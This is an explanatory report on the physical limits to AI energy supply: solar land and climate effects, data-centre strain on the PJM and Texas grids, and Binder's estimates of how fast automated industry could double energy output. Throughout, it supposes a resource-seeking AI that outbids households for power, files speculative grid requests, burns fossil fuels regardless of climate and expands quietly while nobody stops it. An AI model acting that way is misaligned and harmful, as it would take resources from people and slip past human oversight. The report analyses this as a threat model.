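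Solar farms do less harm when crews drive the posts into the ground without levelling it. Grass can grow between the rows, and sheep can graze it. In dry regions the panels' shade keeps the soil moist for longer, and plants sometimes grow better. A field once used for intensive maize farming may even gain insects and birds. An AI that cared only about energy would have no reason to choose this method unless it was also cheaper, which it often is on flat land.

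The loss of farmland is easier to measure. Our example 1 GW solar farm would displace about 80,000 tonnes of maize a year if it were built on good American cropland. A solar farm in a desert would displace no crops and get more sun, but desert wildlife and soils are the slowest to recover.

Solar power needs little water. Cleaning the panels usually takes less than a tenth of a litre per kilowatt-hour, far less than a gas plant's cooling towers evaporate.

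### Materials, waste and emissions

Today's solar panels are mostly glass, with an aluminium frame and thin slices of silicon. Silicon comes from quartz, which is common, but purifying the silicon takes a lot of electricity, much of it from Chinese coal plants. The process also uses acids and produces toxic compounds of silicon and chlorine. Well-run factories recycle these compounds, but some factories have dumped them. Thin lines of silver collect the current in each cell, and copper cables carry it away.

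The table's figures are based on S&P Global's sizing and typical material needs. The copper figure covers only the solar field, and the batteries would need nearly as much again.

| | For 1 GW day and night | For 1 TW day and night | World today, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 4.3 GW | 4.3 TW | about 1 TW of factory capacity |
| Batteries | 14.4 GWh | 14.4 TWh | about 2 TWh made |
| Silver | 43 t | 43,000 t | about 25,000 t mined |
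| Copper | 12,000 t | 12 million t | about 23 million t mined |
| Lithium | 1,400 t | 1.4 million t | about 0.3 million t mined |

Battery supply would limit the first terawatt more than panel supply would. Making enough batteries would take about seven years of the world's current production, including those now meant for cars. Sodium batteries could reduce the need for lithium. Silver is also scarce, since panel makers already use about a quarter of what is mined, but they are learning to replace it with copper.

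Solar panels last 25 to 30 years. The 4.3 GW of panels at our example site would weigh about 215,000 tonnes and leave about 8,600 tonnes of waste in an average year, a small fraction of the ash from a coal plant with the same output. Recyclers can recover the glass and metal, but in most countries it is cheaper to bury old panels, some of which contain small amounts of lead. Supplying a terawatt would take a thousand such sites, which would leave 8.6 million tonnes of waste a year, about a seventh of all the electronic waste the world produces now.

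Solar's emissions come almost entirely from manufacturing. Making and installing a kilowatt of panels releases roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide, and each kilowatt-hour of battery storage adds about 70 kg. Building the example site would therefore release about 5.3 million tonnes, as much as simple-cycle turbines with the same output emit in 13 months. Over 25 years, with the batteries replaced once, the site's emissions would average about 30 kg per megawatt-hour, far below any gas plant's and a few times higher than nuclear power's. An AI that built solar very quickly would still cause a large burst of emissions at the start, unless the factories stopped using coal.

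### Dark panels and local temperature

Panels also change how much sunlight the ground absorbs. Albedo, the share of sunlight a surface reflects, is about 0.35 for bright desert sand and 0.07 for a panel. But a panel turns about a fifth of the light into electricity, which leaves through a cable. The table shows what happens to 1,000 watts of sunlight.

| Surface | Albedo | Absorbed | Left as heat on the spot |
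|---|---|---|---|
| Desert sand | 0.35 | 650 W | 650 W |
| Grassland | 0.2 | 800 W | 800 W, some of which evaporates water |
| Forest | 0.12 | 880 W | 880 W, much of which evaporates water |
| Solar panel | 0.07 | 930 W | 730 W |

A panel above bright sand therefore adds about 80 watts of heat per square metre in full sun. Panels cover a third to a half of the ground in a typical solar farm, so the average over the whole site is about 30 to 40 watts per square metre. Above grass or forest, a panel gives off less heat than the plants absorbed, but clearing the plants also removes the cooling from evaporation.

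These figures assume that the electricity is used far away. A data centre in the middle of the solar field turns that electricity into heat, so the site as a whole gives off all 930 watts. Off-grid AI data centres in bright deserts are therefore close to the worst case for local warming.

Measurements in Arizona differ on when the warming occurs. Greg Barron-Gafford and colleagues reported in 2016 that the air above a solar plant near Tucson was 3 to 4°C warmer at night than over nearby desert. Ashley Broadbent and colleagues, who placed instruments inside and beside a larger plant, found in 2019 that the daily maximum temperature was 1.3°C higher among the panels but saw no clear difference at night. Either result is physically plausible, because panels keep the ground from losing heat to the night sky but also shade it during the day, leaving it less heat to lose.

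### Very large solar farms in the Sahara

One solar farm is too small to change the weather far away, but climate scientists have simulated covering much of the Sahara with panels. In their models, the panels darken the surface, which warms the air above it. The air rises and draws in moist air from the Atlantic, which brings rain. Plants spread, and because they are darker than sand, the ground absorbs still more sunlight.

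In 2018 Yan Li, Eugenia Kalnay and colleagues modelled solar panels across about 9 million square kilometres of the Sahara and its surroundings. At the assumed efficiency of 15%, the panels would produce an average of 79 TW, about four times the energy humanity uses. In the model, the desert warmed by about 1°C and its rainfall rose by about half, though from a very low level. Adding wind farms increased the rain further, especially in the Sahel, the dry grassland south of the desert.

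In 2021, Zhengyao Lu and colleagues used a more complete model, in which the ocean and sea ice could respond. When panels covered 20% of the Sahara, the desert warmed by 1.5°C and the planet by 0.16°C. At 50% coverage, the desert warmed by 2.5°C and the planet by 0.39°C. The tropical rain belt shifted north, which brought rain to the Sahara and drought to the Amazon. The Arctic lost sea ice, and tropical cyclones became more active. They note that similar changes seem to have happened about 6,000 years ago, when the Sahara was green for natural reasons. This makes the general pattern more believable but doesn't confirm the amounts.

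In 2024 Jingchao Long, Lu and colleagues used the same kind of simulation to study clouds. Changes in cloud cover reduced the sunlight available for solar power in North Africa, the Middle East, southern Europe and India, and increased it in parts of South America, southern Africa and Scandinavia. The changes were mostly a few percent. An AI that covered the Sahara with solar panels would slightly reduce their output and that of other people's panels in the regions that lost sunlight.

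The studies have several weaknesses. Their models treat a solar farm as a uniformly darker surface that appears all at once, and they divide the world into cells about 100 km or more across, too large to show individual storms. Climate models disagree about Sahel rainfall even without any panels. The results also depend on the assumed panel efficiency. A 15%-efficient panel turns about 780 of every 1,000 watts of sunlight into heat, 130 more than bright sand does. A modern 22%-efficient panel turns 710 into heat, so it would cause roughly half as much extra heating if the electricity were used elsewhere.

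The panels would also replace fuel that causes warming of its own. Panels on 20% of the Sahara could produce about 20 TW. Simple-cycle gas turbines with the same output would warm the planet by 0.16°C in about four years and keep warming it, while the panels' albedo effect would level off once they were in place.

An AI's first terawatt of solar power would need less than 1% of the Sahara's area. At that size, local damage to soil and wildlife would matter much more than any shift in the rain belt.

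## What happens to electricity grids on each path?

A gas plant or solar field affects land and air in much the same way no matter who uses its electricity. Its effect on people's power supply depends on whether an AI shares a grid with them, and on whether the AI adds supply or takes electricity they were already using.

### What a grid does

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so operators have to match supply to demand every second. In North America, the generators turn in step and make the current alternate 60 times a second. They slow down when demand exceeds supply and speed up when demand drops. Their heavy spinning parts resist the change, which gives other plants a few seconds to adjust. If the frequency or voltage still moves too far, equipment disconnects to protect itself, and one disconnection can set off others until a whole region loses power.

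Operators also need spare plants for breakdowns and for very hot or cold days. PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people, aims to have 20% more capacity than its forecast peak demand. That should limit shortages to about one day in ten years. Spare plants can't help a city, though, if the transmission lines between them and the city are full.

A large data centre can reach a gigawatt of demand in two years, faster than most power plants or transmission lines can be built. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) projects that American data centres will add 21 GW of demand in 2026, while the grid gains about 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can rely on. *Load at Play* (Nieboer, 2026) cites an Enverus forecast of only 62 GW of new data centres through 2030. New supply could just about cover that if no other demand grew.

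### Drawing on the existing grid

PJM uses auctions to pay power plants for being available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. Nearly every plant gets the same price, so even a small shortage raises payments to plants that have been running for decades. The table combines PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with estimates by PJM's independent market monitor, as reported in Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* (2026).

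| Year, from June | Price per MW per day | Total | Attributed to data centres | Reserve bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 14.7% |

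A cap held down prices in the last three auctions. PJM estimated in a simulation that the latest one would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap. Customers don't pay the full total, because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts.

Households pay these prices through their electricity bills. A home that draws 3 kW when the grid is at its peak needs 0.003 MW of capacity, so the jump from $28.92 to $269.92 per MW-day adds about $22 a month. In June 2025, New Jersey's utility board reported increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month and attributed them mainly to PJM's capacity prices, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026).

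It is less certain how much of this is due to data centres. The monitor's figures compare the real auctions with hypothetical ones without data-centre demand. Over the same period, PJM lost more than 9 GW of old plants and gave wind and solar less credit as reserves. In the first seven months of 2026, wholesale power cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour, up from $79.57 a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $10.48 of the 2026 cost through the capacity market, Utility Dive (2026) reports. Even if all of the $10.48 were new, it would explain only 28% of the rise. But the estimate leaves out data centres' effect on electricity prices and transmission costs, so their full share could be larger.

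The monitor found that forecasts of speculative data centres raised the price in the December 2025 auction by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised it by only 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). An AI that filed connection requests at many sites to keep its options open could therefore raise other people's bills without using any electricity.

PJM's latest auction secured only 525 MW of new capacity and upgrades, despite high prices that are supposed to attract new power plants, and left PJM 6,831 MW short of its target. PJM still expects to meet demand, but with more risk. Its board has also planned a registry of large users whose power it could cut when the system is under stress, according to National Law Review's *PJM's Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). An AI connected to this grid might still lose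 power at those times.

### The pause in Texas

Texas has no capacity auction, so the strain there was easiest to see in the queue for grid connections. By August 2026 the queue held more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 GW, five times the state's record demand of 91 GW. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. The grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large users the same day and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more.

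National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted this pause. ERCOT was due to report to state regulators by 10 December. When it first sorted the queue in September, it excluded 302 GW of requests from the group study and conditionally put 66 GW in the top tier. That tier alone would add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of the state's record.

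On 21 September, Abbott also halted environmental permitting for data centres, which had resumed by 16 November. On-site gas plants need air permits from the same agency, so an AI couldn't have avoided the governor's orders just by leaving the grid.

### Gigawatts that disappear at once

Data centres can also endanger a grid that has plenty of power. On 22 July 2026, equipment failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia. The grid's protection systems isolated the fault correctly, but the disturbance made many data centres switch to backup power within seconds. PJM, the grid operator, lost about 3,800 MW of demand, its largest loss of this kind, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026). That was nearly 4% of the grid's load.

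*Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that sensors picked up the disturbance as far away as Chicago. When demand vanishes, generators have to cut their output quickly or the frequency and voltage rise. The demand can return just as suddenly. Operators stabilised the system within minutes, and there was no widespread blackout. However, a similar event two years earlier had involved only 1.5 GW, from 60 data centres, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*.

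Each data centre was protecting its own chips, but so many reacting in the same way endangered the grid. Batteries could power the chips through a short dip while the site stayed connected. In November PJM asked federal regulators to approve rules requiring large computing sites to stay connected during such faults, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

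AI training also causes rapid swings in demand, which xAI had to absorb with batteries in Memphis. Those swings were 10 to 20 MW at a data centre of roughly 150 MW. If they grew in proportion, demand at a 1 GW site would swing by around 100 MW several times a second, much faster than a power plant can change its output. Swings that repeat at certain frequencies can also make distant generators speed up and slow down against each other.

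### Buying up existing plants

Buying the output of a running plant, as in Google's deal for Constellation's reactors, adds no supply, so the plant's previous customers have to find other power. Whether the data centre connects through the grid or sits beside the plant makes little difference to them.

Amazon has contracted for 1,200 MW beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, with the full amount due by 2032. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count about 2.9 GW of announced projects of this kind in the state. Texas regulators can reject such a deal. They can also require the data centre to cut its use in an emergency, or the plant to make its power available to everyone else.

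Other customers would find it hard to outbid an AI. A gigawatt used all year costs about $1 billion at PJM's 2026 wholesale price, and at the rate Microsoft pays Nebius, a gigawatt of computing earns $11.6 billion. Most of that revenue goes towards the chips, but once they are installed, their owner could pay several times the present electricity price before switching them off made sense. An aluminium smelter would shut down at a much lower price. Households use only slightly less electricity when prices rise, so they would mostly pay more.

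PJM forecasts a peak of about 164 GW for 2028/29, so its 14.7% reserve is about 24 GW of spare capacity. An AI that took 24 GW of existing supply would leave nothing to spare at the peak, even if every plant worked. High prices would encourage companies to build more, but the last few auctions suggest this would take years.

### Building its own gas plants

On-site gas plants spare other customers most of these problems at first. But if they spread, they form a second power system that shares very little with the public one. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028.

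A grid needs fewer spare plants because its plants rarely break down at the same time, while an isolated site has to provide its own backup. Some developers accept more interruptions instead. Many of Meta's AI data centres, for example, aim to run only 99% of the time and have no backup generators. An isolated site's spare generators also can't supply a nearby town during a shortage.

Both systems still buy from some of the same factories. Good (2026) reports that long waits for large gas turbines are one reason power companies such as Constellation and Vistra have not added capacity quickly. Data centres mostly buy smaller machines, so they compete with utilities less directly than the total orders suggest. But every plant needs transformers, and the wait for the type that connects a generator to the grid has grown from about 18 months to between three and four years. An AI that also bought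 large turbines would directly delay plants meant to supply other people.

The two systems also share a gas supply. If 50 GW of simple-cycle turbines ran at 60% of capacity, they would burn about 75 billion cubic metres a year, around 7% of American production. Drillers could probably supply that if demand rose slowly. A faster rise would push up prices for homes that heat with gas and for the gas plants that make up 46% of PJM's capacity. Each extra dollar per million British thermal units of gas adds about $7 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from a combined-cycle plant. The strain on supply would be worst during a severe cold spell, when heating demand peaks and wells can freeze.

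Most developers of these sites eventually want a grid connection. At the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Abilene, Texas, the first buildings needed up to 300 MW, but only about 200 MW of grid power had been approved. The developer, Crusoe, installed gas turbines and plans to keep them as backup once more grid power arrives. Other customers then face the same added demand they would have faced without the turbines, but a few years later.

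A late connection can work well if the site agrees to limits. New Texas rules allow a data centre that needs 1,000 MW to connect on condition that it never takes more than, say, 100 MW from the grid and generates the rest itself. A site with a full connection could also run its generators during shortages. But shortages often come on hot days, when generator exhaust would add to smog.

### Distant solar farms and large reactors

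New solar farms and reactors often add supply far from where it is needed, because the best solar land is far from most cities and large reactors need a lot of cooling water. The SunZia line, built to carry wind power about 890 km from New Mexico to Arizona, has a capacity of 3 GW. Carrying a terawatt would take more than 300 lines of that size. SunZia's developers proposed it in 2006 and started building in 2023. China has built a 12 GW line over 3,300 km in less than four years, so the American delay is mostly due to permits and land rights.

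The transmission capacity needed also depends on where the batteries are. The 1 GW solar system in West Texas described earlier has 4.3 GW of panels. If the batteries are beside the panels, the line carries only 1 GW, day and night. If the batteries are at the data centre, the line may have to carry 3 or 4 GW around noon and nothing after dark.

An AI could avoid most of this by building its data centres beside the solar panels, since moving data is much easier than moving electricity. It would need long transmission lines mainly for factories that can't move, or to share power between regions with different weather.

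If the AI relies on the grid when its solar panels produce too little, other power plants have to stay ready to supply it. The grid operator PJM has 16.3 GW of solar, but solar made up only about 1% of the dependable capacity it secured in July, according to PJM (2026). Many of the hours when PJM is most likely to run short of power are dark winter hours. Batteries help, but once they cover the short gaps, each additional four-hour battery helps less, because the remaining risk is a shortage that lasts all night.

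A reactor runs through the night but can stop without warning. The grid then loses a gigawatt or more at once, so operators have to keep at least that much power ready at short notice. Reactors also stop for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel. An AI with one reactor would need to replace all of its output during that time, while an AI with 20 would need only a few spares. Running reactors entirely off the grid is difficult because they need power for cooling after they shut down. American rules require large reactors to have two separate connections to outside power.

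### Who pays

| Path | Who bears most of the cost to the grid | What would shift it to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existing grid | All customers in the region, through capacity and transmission charges | Making large users pay for the plants and lines they need |
| Existing plants | Customers who lose cheap power and must pay for a replacement | Requiring the AI to add as much supply as it takes |
| Its own gas plants | The AI at first, then gas customers if supply lags | Limits on what it can draw from the grid later |
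| Distant solar or reactors | Whoever pays for the lines and backup | Building beside the source, or paying for the line |

People may have to pay for transmission lines that serve data centres in other states. Maryland's consumer advocate complains that PJM's rules charge the state's customers $2 billion for lines serving data centres, hardly any of which are in Maryland (Phillips, 2026, *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*).

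Governments are starting to shift these costs. Texas has proposed a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of their connection facilities, plus a minimum bill based on the power they reserved. PJM wants to buy 6.8 GW of new supply in a special auction. Federal regulators questioned its first plan because households might have to pay for data centres. In October, PJM proposed dividing the cost according to the growth of large users in each area.

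An AI with data-centre revenues could afford such charges. At the special auction's maximum price of $555 per megawatt per day, a gigawatt of new capacity would cost about $200 million a year, less than 2% of what a gigawatt of computing earns at Microsoft's price. The charge would protect other customers' bills without slowing the AI much. But it wouldn't create new supply straight away, so for the first few years any large amount of power the AI took from the grid would leave less for everyone else.

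## How fast could machines double an energy supply?

So far, every energy source has grown only as fast as people could build it. If robots did the mining, manufacturing and construction, an energy supply could power its own expansion. How fast it grew would then depend largely on how much energy it takes to build a power system and how soon the finished system produces that much energy.

### Energy payback time

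Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time is ten days, because after ten days it has delivered enough energy to make another panel.

The supply can double in less than ten days because new panels help to build the next ones. If a supply delivers power P and has a payback time T, each extra watt of output costs as much energy as one watt delivers in time T. When all the energy goes into expansion, the supply grows at the rate

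dP/dt = P ÷ T

This is exponential growth at a rate of 1/T. The doubling time is T × ln 2, or about 0.69 T, so the panels in the example could double in 6.9 days.

No supply can grow faster than this. An AI that used half of its energy to run chips would need at least twice as long to double its supply. Building factories and moving materials slow growth further.

Gas can power the construction of more gas plants, but each new plant makes the remaining gas run out sooner. Solar supply can keep growing as factories make more collectors, until land or materials run short.

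Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, so in principle they could double every eight months. The world's solar capacity is growing much more slowly, so energy is not currently limiting its growth.

### An economy that builds itself

The most detailed estimates come from Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. His four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, posted in 2026 under the name djbinder, studies an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. The same physical limits would apply to a hostile AI, though Binder isn't writing about one.

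*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains the idea for general readers. Today, an extra factory is of little use without people to run it. If factories could also make their own workers, an economy could put most of its output into building more factories.

His calculations use the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry has. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow when it reinvests everything it makes.

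| Energy supply | Highest growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 1.15 a year | 7 months |
| Electricity from current solar panels | 0.48 a year | 17 months |

Each doubling time is 0.69 divided by the corresponding growth rate. Both cases assume that factories run nearly all the time, as they might in a national emergency, and that nobody spends anything on equipment that only human workers need. Neither case includes construction delays.

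With current solar panels, electricity generation is the slowest industry to reproduce itself. Its payback time in the model is 1.6 years, which would limit growth to 0.64 a year even if everything else took no resources to produce. The other industries' needs lower the rate to 0.48 a year.

Energy matters less in the fossil-fuel case. Oil and gas extraction is again the slowest industry, but its payback time is only about 40 days. Most of the limit on growth comes from the many industries that need one another's products. If energy were free, the growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year.

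Binder's article gives longer doubling times because it assumes smaller changes to how factories work today. Output would double in about a year with the present energy mix, and in closer to two years if solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replaced fossil fuels. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

### The first doubling takes longest

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mainly of mines, smelters and machine factories. Today's economy makes far more consumer goods and services, and few machine tools. Binder therefore modelled the shift from today's economy to that one in 71 industries, holding people's consumption at its current level.

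Utilities, which supply electricity and gas, grow more slowly than the other important industries. The table shows how many years after full automation their output would reach each level.

| Utilities output | Factories run present hours | Factories run nearly all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

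Machinery and metal production could double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what a fast-growing economy would need. Power generation would take longer to double at first, because it is already a large industry and expanding it takes a lot of equipment. Later doublings would be quicker because the economy would already have built the factories it needs.

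Construction delays averaging four to six months would raise the 2.4 years to about four. In the least favourable combination Binder reports, where people invest only 30% of output and delays average a year, the first doubling takes just under seven years.

In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of national output in robot factories doubles the economy's total output in about five years, and even 0.1% is enough to double it in about twelve. A patient AI could therefore start small, provided nobody stopped it during those years.

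All of these timetables start when robots can do every job, and none includes a forecast of when that will be. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, includes an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. The note estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because more productive workers could double output, better-run organisations could triple it, and more people doing manual work could double it again.

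If solar builders increased their 2026 pace tenfold, they would install about 5 TW of panels a year. At today's capacity factor, those panels would add around 0.6 TW of average output, or 3% of humanity's energy use. A single tenfold increase wouldn't keep the energy supply doubling, because the pace of installation would have to keep rising.

After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories that can copy themselves about once a year. They think only nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, could double in days or weeks. Their yearly figure roughly agrees with Binder's, although he based his on much more detailed industrial data.

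### How long fossil fuels would last

If fossil fuels allow the fastest growth with today's technology, an AI might try to keep using them. According to the earlier formula, the reserves would last 5.5 years if energy use started at humanity's 20 TW and doubled every year. At the seven-month doubling time in Binder's model, the reserves would last 3.7 years, and even the much larger resources would last only 5.5 years.

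A single AI would take longer to exhaust fossil reserves because it would start with much less power. If it began at 1 GW and doubled its use every year, while everyone else kept using 20 TW of fossil energy, the reserves would last about 19 years. The AI's share would look unimportant for most of that time. After ten years it would be using about 1 TW, a twentieth of what people use.

If energy use doubled every year, about half of the fuel would be burned in the final year. With total use starting at 20 TW, that year would release about 1.8 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly 50 times present annual emissions and enough to warm the planet by about 0.8°C. A year before the fuel ran out, about half the reserves would still be in the ground, so they might not look scarce.

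Oil would run short before coal or gas. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and companies could recover only about 1,500 billion more. Growing it to five times its size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Companies can make liquid fuel from coal or gas, and electric machines can replace many engines, so running out of oil would force a change of equipment but wouldn't end growth.

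Gas could support an economy roughly eight to ten times as large as today's, and coal could support an even larger one. Binder therefore thinks the climate would limit fossil fuel use before supply did, but that depends on somebody caring about the climate. An AI that didn't care could keep burning coal, though at these growth rates it would still need another source within a few years.

### A solar field that lasts one year

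Binder then asks how quickly an energy source could produce the energy used to build it if technology improved. He finds that, at the physical limits, fossil fuels, fission and solar power could all do this within days or weeks. He chooses solar because fossil fuels run out and reactors take a long time to build, and he expects fusion plants to take even longer.

Most of a solar panel's weight is glass and metal that help it survive outdoors for 25 years. If a supply doubles every few weeks, most of its panels are less than a month old. Making them last for decades would use energy that could make more panels, so Binder designs everything to last only one year.

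His panel is a plastic film about 85 micrometres thick, slightly thicker than a hair. A machine rolls it out on the ground, as farmers do with plastic sheeting, and steel staples hold it down. A square metre weighs about 100 grams with the staples, compared with roughly 11 kilograms for an ordinary panel.

Two layers of perovskite inside the film turn light into electricity. Perovskites are crystals that absorb light so well that each layer needs to be only half a micrometre thick. The upper layer absorbs mostly visible light, and the lower layer absorbs infrared light that passes through the upper one. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out water.

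A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The film converts 25% of that, and dust, heat and wiring take away a fifth of the result, which leaves

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

Making a square metre of film takes 4.08 megajoules. At 40 watts, the film delivers that much in 28 hours.

The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the film does. For power at night, Binder uses iron-air batteries. Charging one turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging it lets the iron rust again. These batteries return about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium batteries, but they take far less energy to make because iron ore needs little processing.

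The table shows a system that supplies steady power 1,000 km from the solar field, using the energy that today's industrial processes need.

| Part | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.154 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.572 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.174 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The electrical equipment accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total, so an AI could save more energy by moving its factories closer to the solar field than by improving the film. Even if every industrial process reached its thermodynamic limit, the payback time would fall only to about 3.4 days.

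### From payback time to doubling time

A payback time of 10.4 days would let the supply double in about a week if factories took no energy to build. But smelters, workshops and vehicles do take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has little time to recover it.

One of Binder's examples is a large electric pot that smelts aluminium for power lines. Building the pot takes 2.6 terajoules. It produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 62 terajoules. After about 16 days, the pot has used as much energy making aluminium as it took to build. Binder calls this its breakeven time.

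If the pot runs for years, the energy used to build it hardly matters. In an economy that grows at a rate g per day, however, the average pot is only 1/g days old, so the energy used to build it is spread over much less aluminium. This multiplies the energy needed to make each tonne of aluminium by 1 + 16g.

Binder makes the same correction for all 36 processes that the solar system needs. For each one, he multiplies its share of the 10.4 days by its breakeven time. These products add up to 154 days squared, so the full payback time is

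T = 10.4 + 154g

Since the growth rate can't exceed 1/T, the fastest possible growth satisfies

10.4g + 154g² = 1

The solution is

g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) ÷ (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day

Dividing 0.69 by 0.054 gives a doubling time of about 13 days.

Delays such as construction time raise the doubling time somewhat, to 16 days. Energy that goes into a factory ten days early could have built more solar panels in the meantime. At this growth rate, it would have multiplied by e^0.54, or about 1.7, so each unit used early counts as 1.7 units. Binder allows two to three weeks to build most factories, and up to five for the hottest furnaces, which crack if workers heat them too quickly.

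He repeated the calculation for systems without batteries and for factories beside the solar field.

| System | Payback time | Doubling time | With delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the factories, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Beside the factories, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

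When power has to travel far, batteries beside the panels speed up growth. They even out the supply, and a line that carries steady power needs less metal than one built for the midday peak.

If every step in the supply chain also had to wait up to twelve days for transport, the doubling times would still range from about ten days to a month. Factories as heavy as today's would lengthen the 13-day doubling time to 32 days, before counting any delays. The result depends on the film, the batteries and the robots working, but not on getting every factory design right.

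A 1 GW supply that doubled every 16 days would match humanity's energy use in under eight months. Binder's calculation shows that energy requirements alone wouldn't prevent this, but not that the rest of an economy could grow as fast.

### What nobody has demonstrated

Nobody makes this film at scale. The best laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, but cells usually lose some efficiency when manufacturers join them into larger panels. Water also breaks down perovskites, and it is uncertain whether coatings this thin would keep them dry for a year outdoors.

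A shorter film life would do little harm during fast growth, because if the supply doubles every 16 days, only about 2% of the film is more than three months old. But once growth stopped, film that lasted three months would need replacing four times a year, which would produce four times as much waste as film that lasted a year.

The batteries need a catalyst that helps iron react with oxygen from the air. Researchers have run it for hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. Simpler catalysts could replace it and would lower the batteries' efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

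Many of the factory estimates also come from Claude, Anthropic's AI system, which Binder used to help design the solar power system, work out the lightest factory for each process and estimate how long each factory would take to build. He compared the ten most important processes with similar American industries and found that most of the proposed plants were one to six times lighter. Freight transport was the exception, at 19 times lighter, because the vehicles in his model run day and night. These comparisons catch large errors, but nobody has built any of these plants.

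The energy calculation includes some machines for transport and installation, but not the long supply chains behind a robot's motors, sensors and processors. Binder accepts that these supply chains could limit growth more than energy does.

### Objections to very fast growth

Some readers of the series expect advanced chips to be the main limit. Chip factories need extremely precise machines from a few specialised suppliers, and more money can't immediately produce more of them. Binder replies that chips make up a small part of an automated economy's equipment, so such an economy could expand the chip industry early to allow for long waits. He also expects AI to need less computing power for the same work over time.

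His reply is persuasive for doubling about once a year, which would leave time to expand the suppliers too, but much weaker for doubling every two weeks. Input-output tables group all chip factories into broad industries, so they can't show whether a single type of machine would delay the rest. Older chips, which are easier to make, might be good enough for many robots.

Other critics point to jobs that resist automation. Economists call these weak links, because the slowest necessary task can limit total output even when machines do all the others well. One weak-link model predicts explosive growth eventually, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. Binder answers that workers freed from automated jobs could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow up to twentyfold with the same number of workers.

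That reply holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. It may also apply less to an AI than to a country, because an AI acting against people's wishes couldn't count on humans to do those jobs.

Another objection is that people would soon have all the goods they wanted, so there would be no reason for factories to keep doubling. This is reasonable for an ordinary economy, although military competition could keep demand high. It applies much less to a resource-seeking AI, which would want the extra energy and machines for itself.

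The calculation also leaves out permits and property rights. It includes a day and a half for putting up a section of overhead power line. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* says that high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more, mainly because of permits, route planning and lawsuits. Robots could build the line faster, but a court case would take as long as before.

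Binder agrees that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it could stop growth permanently. An automated economy could start almost anywhere, and a country that refused to allow one would fall behind. This explains why some government might allow it, but not why its neighbours would accept a solar field that doubled every two weeks. At that speed, the field would reach a border or a city within months.

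Bad weather is a smaller problem, though it would slow growth somewhat. The design stores about 13 hours of power, enough for a night but not for a cloudy week, so the factories would sometimes have to pause.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. Binder makes a good case that energy and raw materials wouldn't rule out yearly doubling, but the two-week figure is best read as the maximum speed for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

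### Land, minerals and waste

The area of film needed is the power divided by 40 watts per square metre. For the system with batteries and a 1,000 km power line, storage and transmission losses raise the area by about half. The waste figures are based on a one-year life for all the film.

| | 18 TW | 1 PW |
|---|---|---|
| Film, before storage and line losses | 450,000 km² | 25 million km² |
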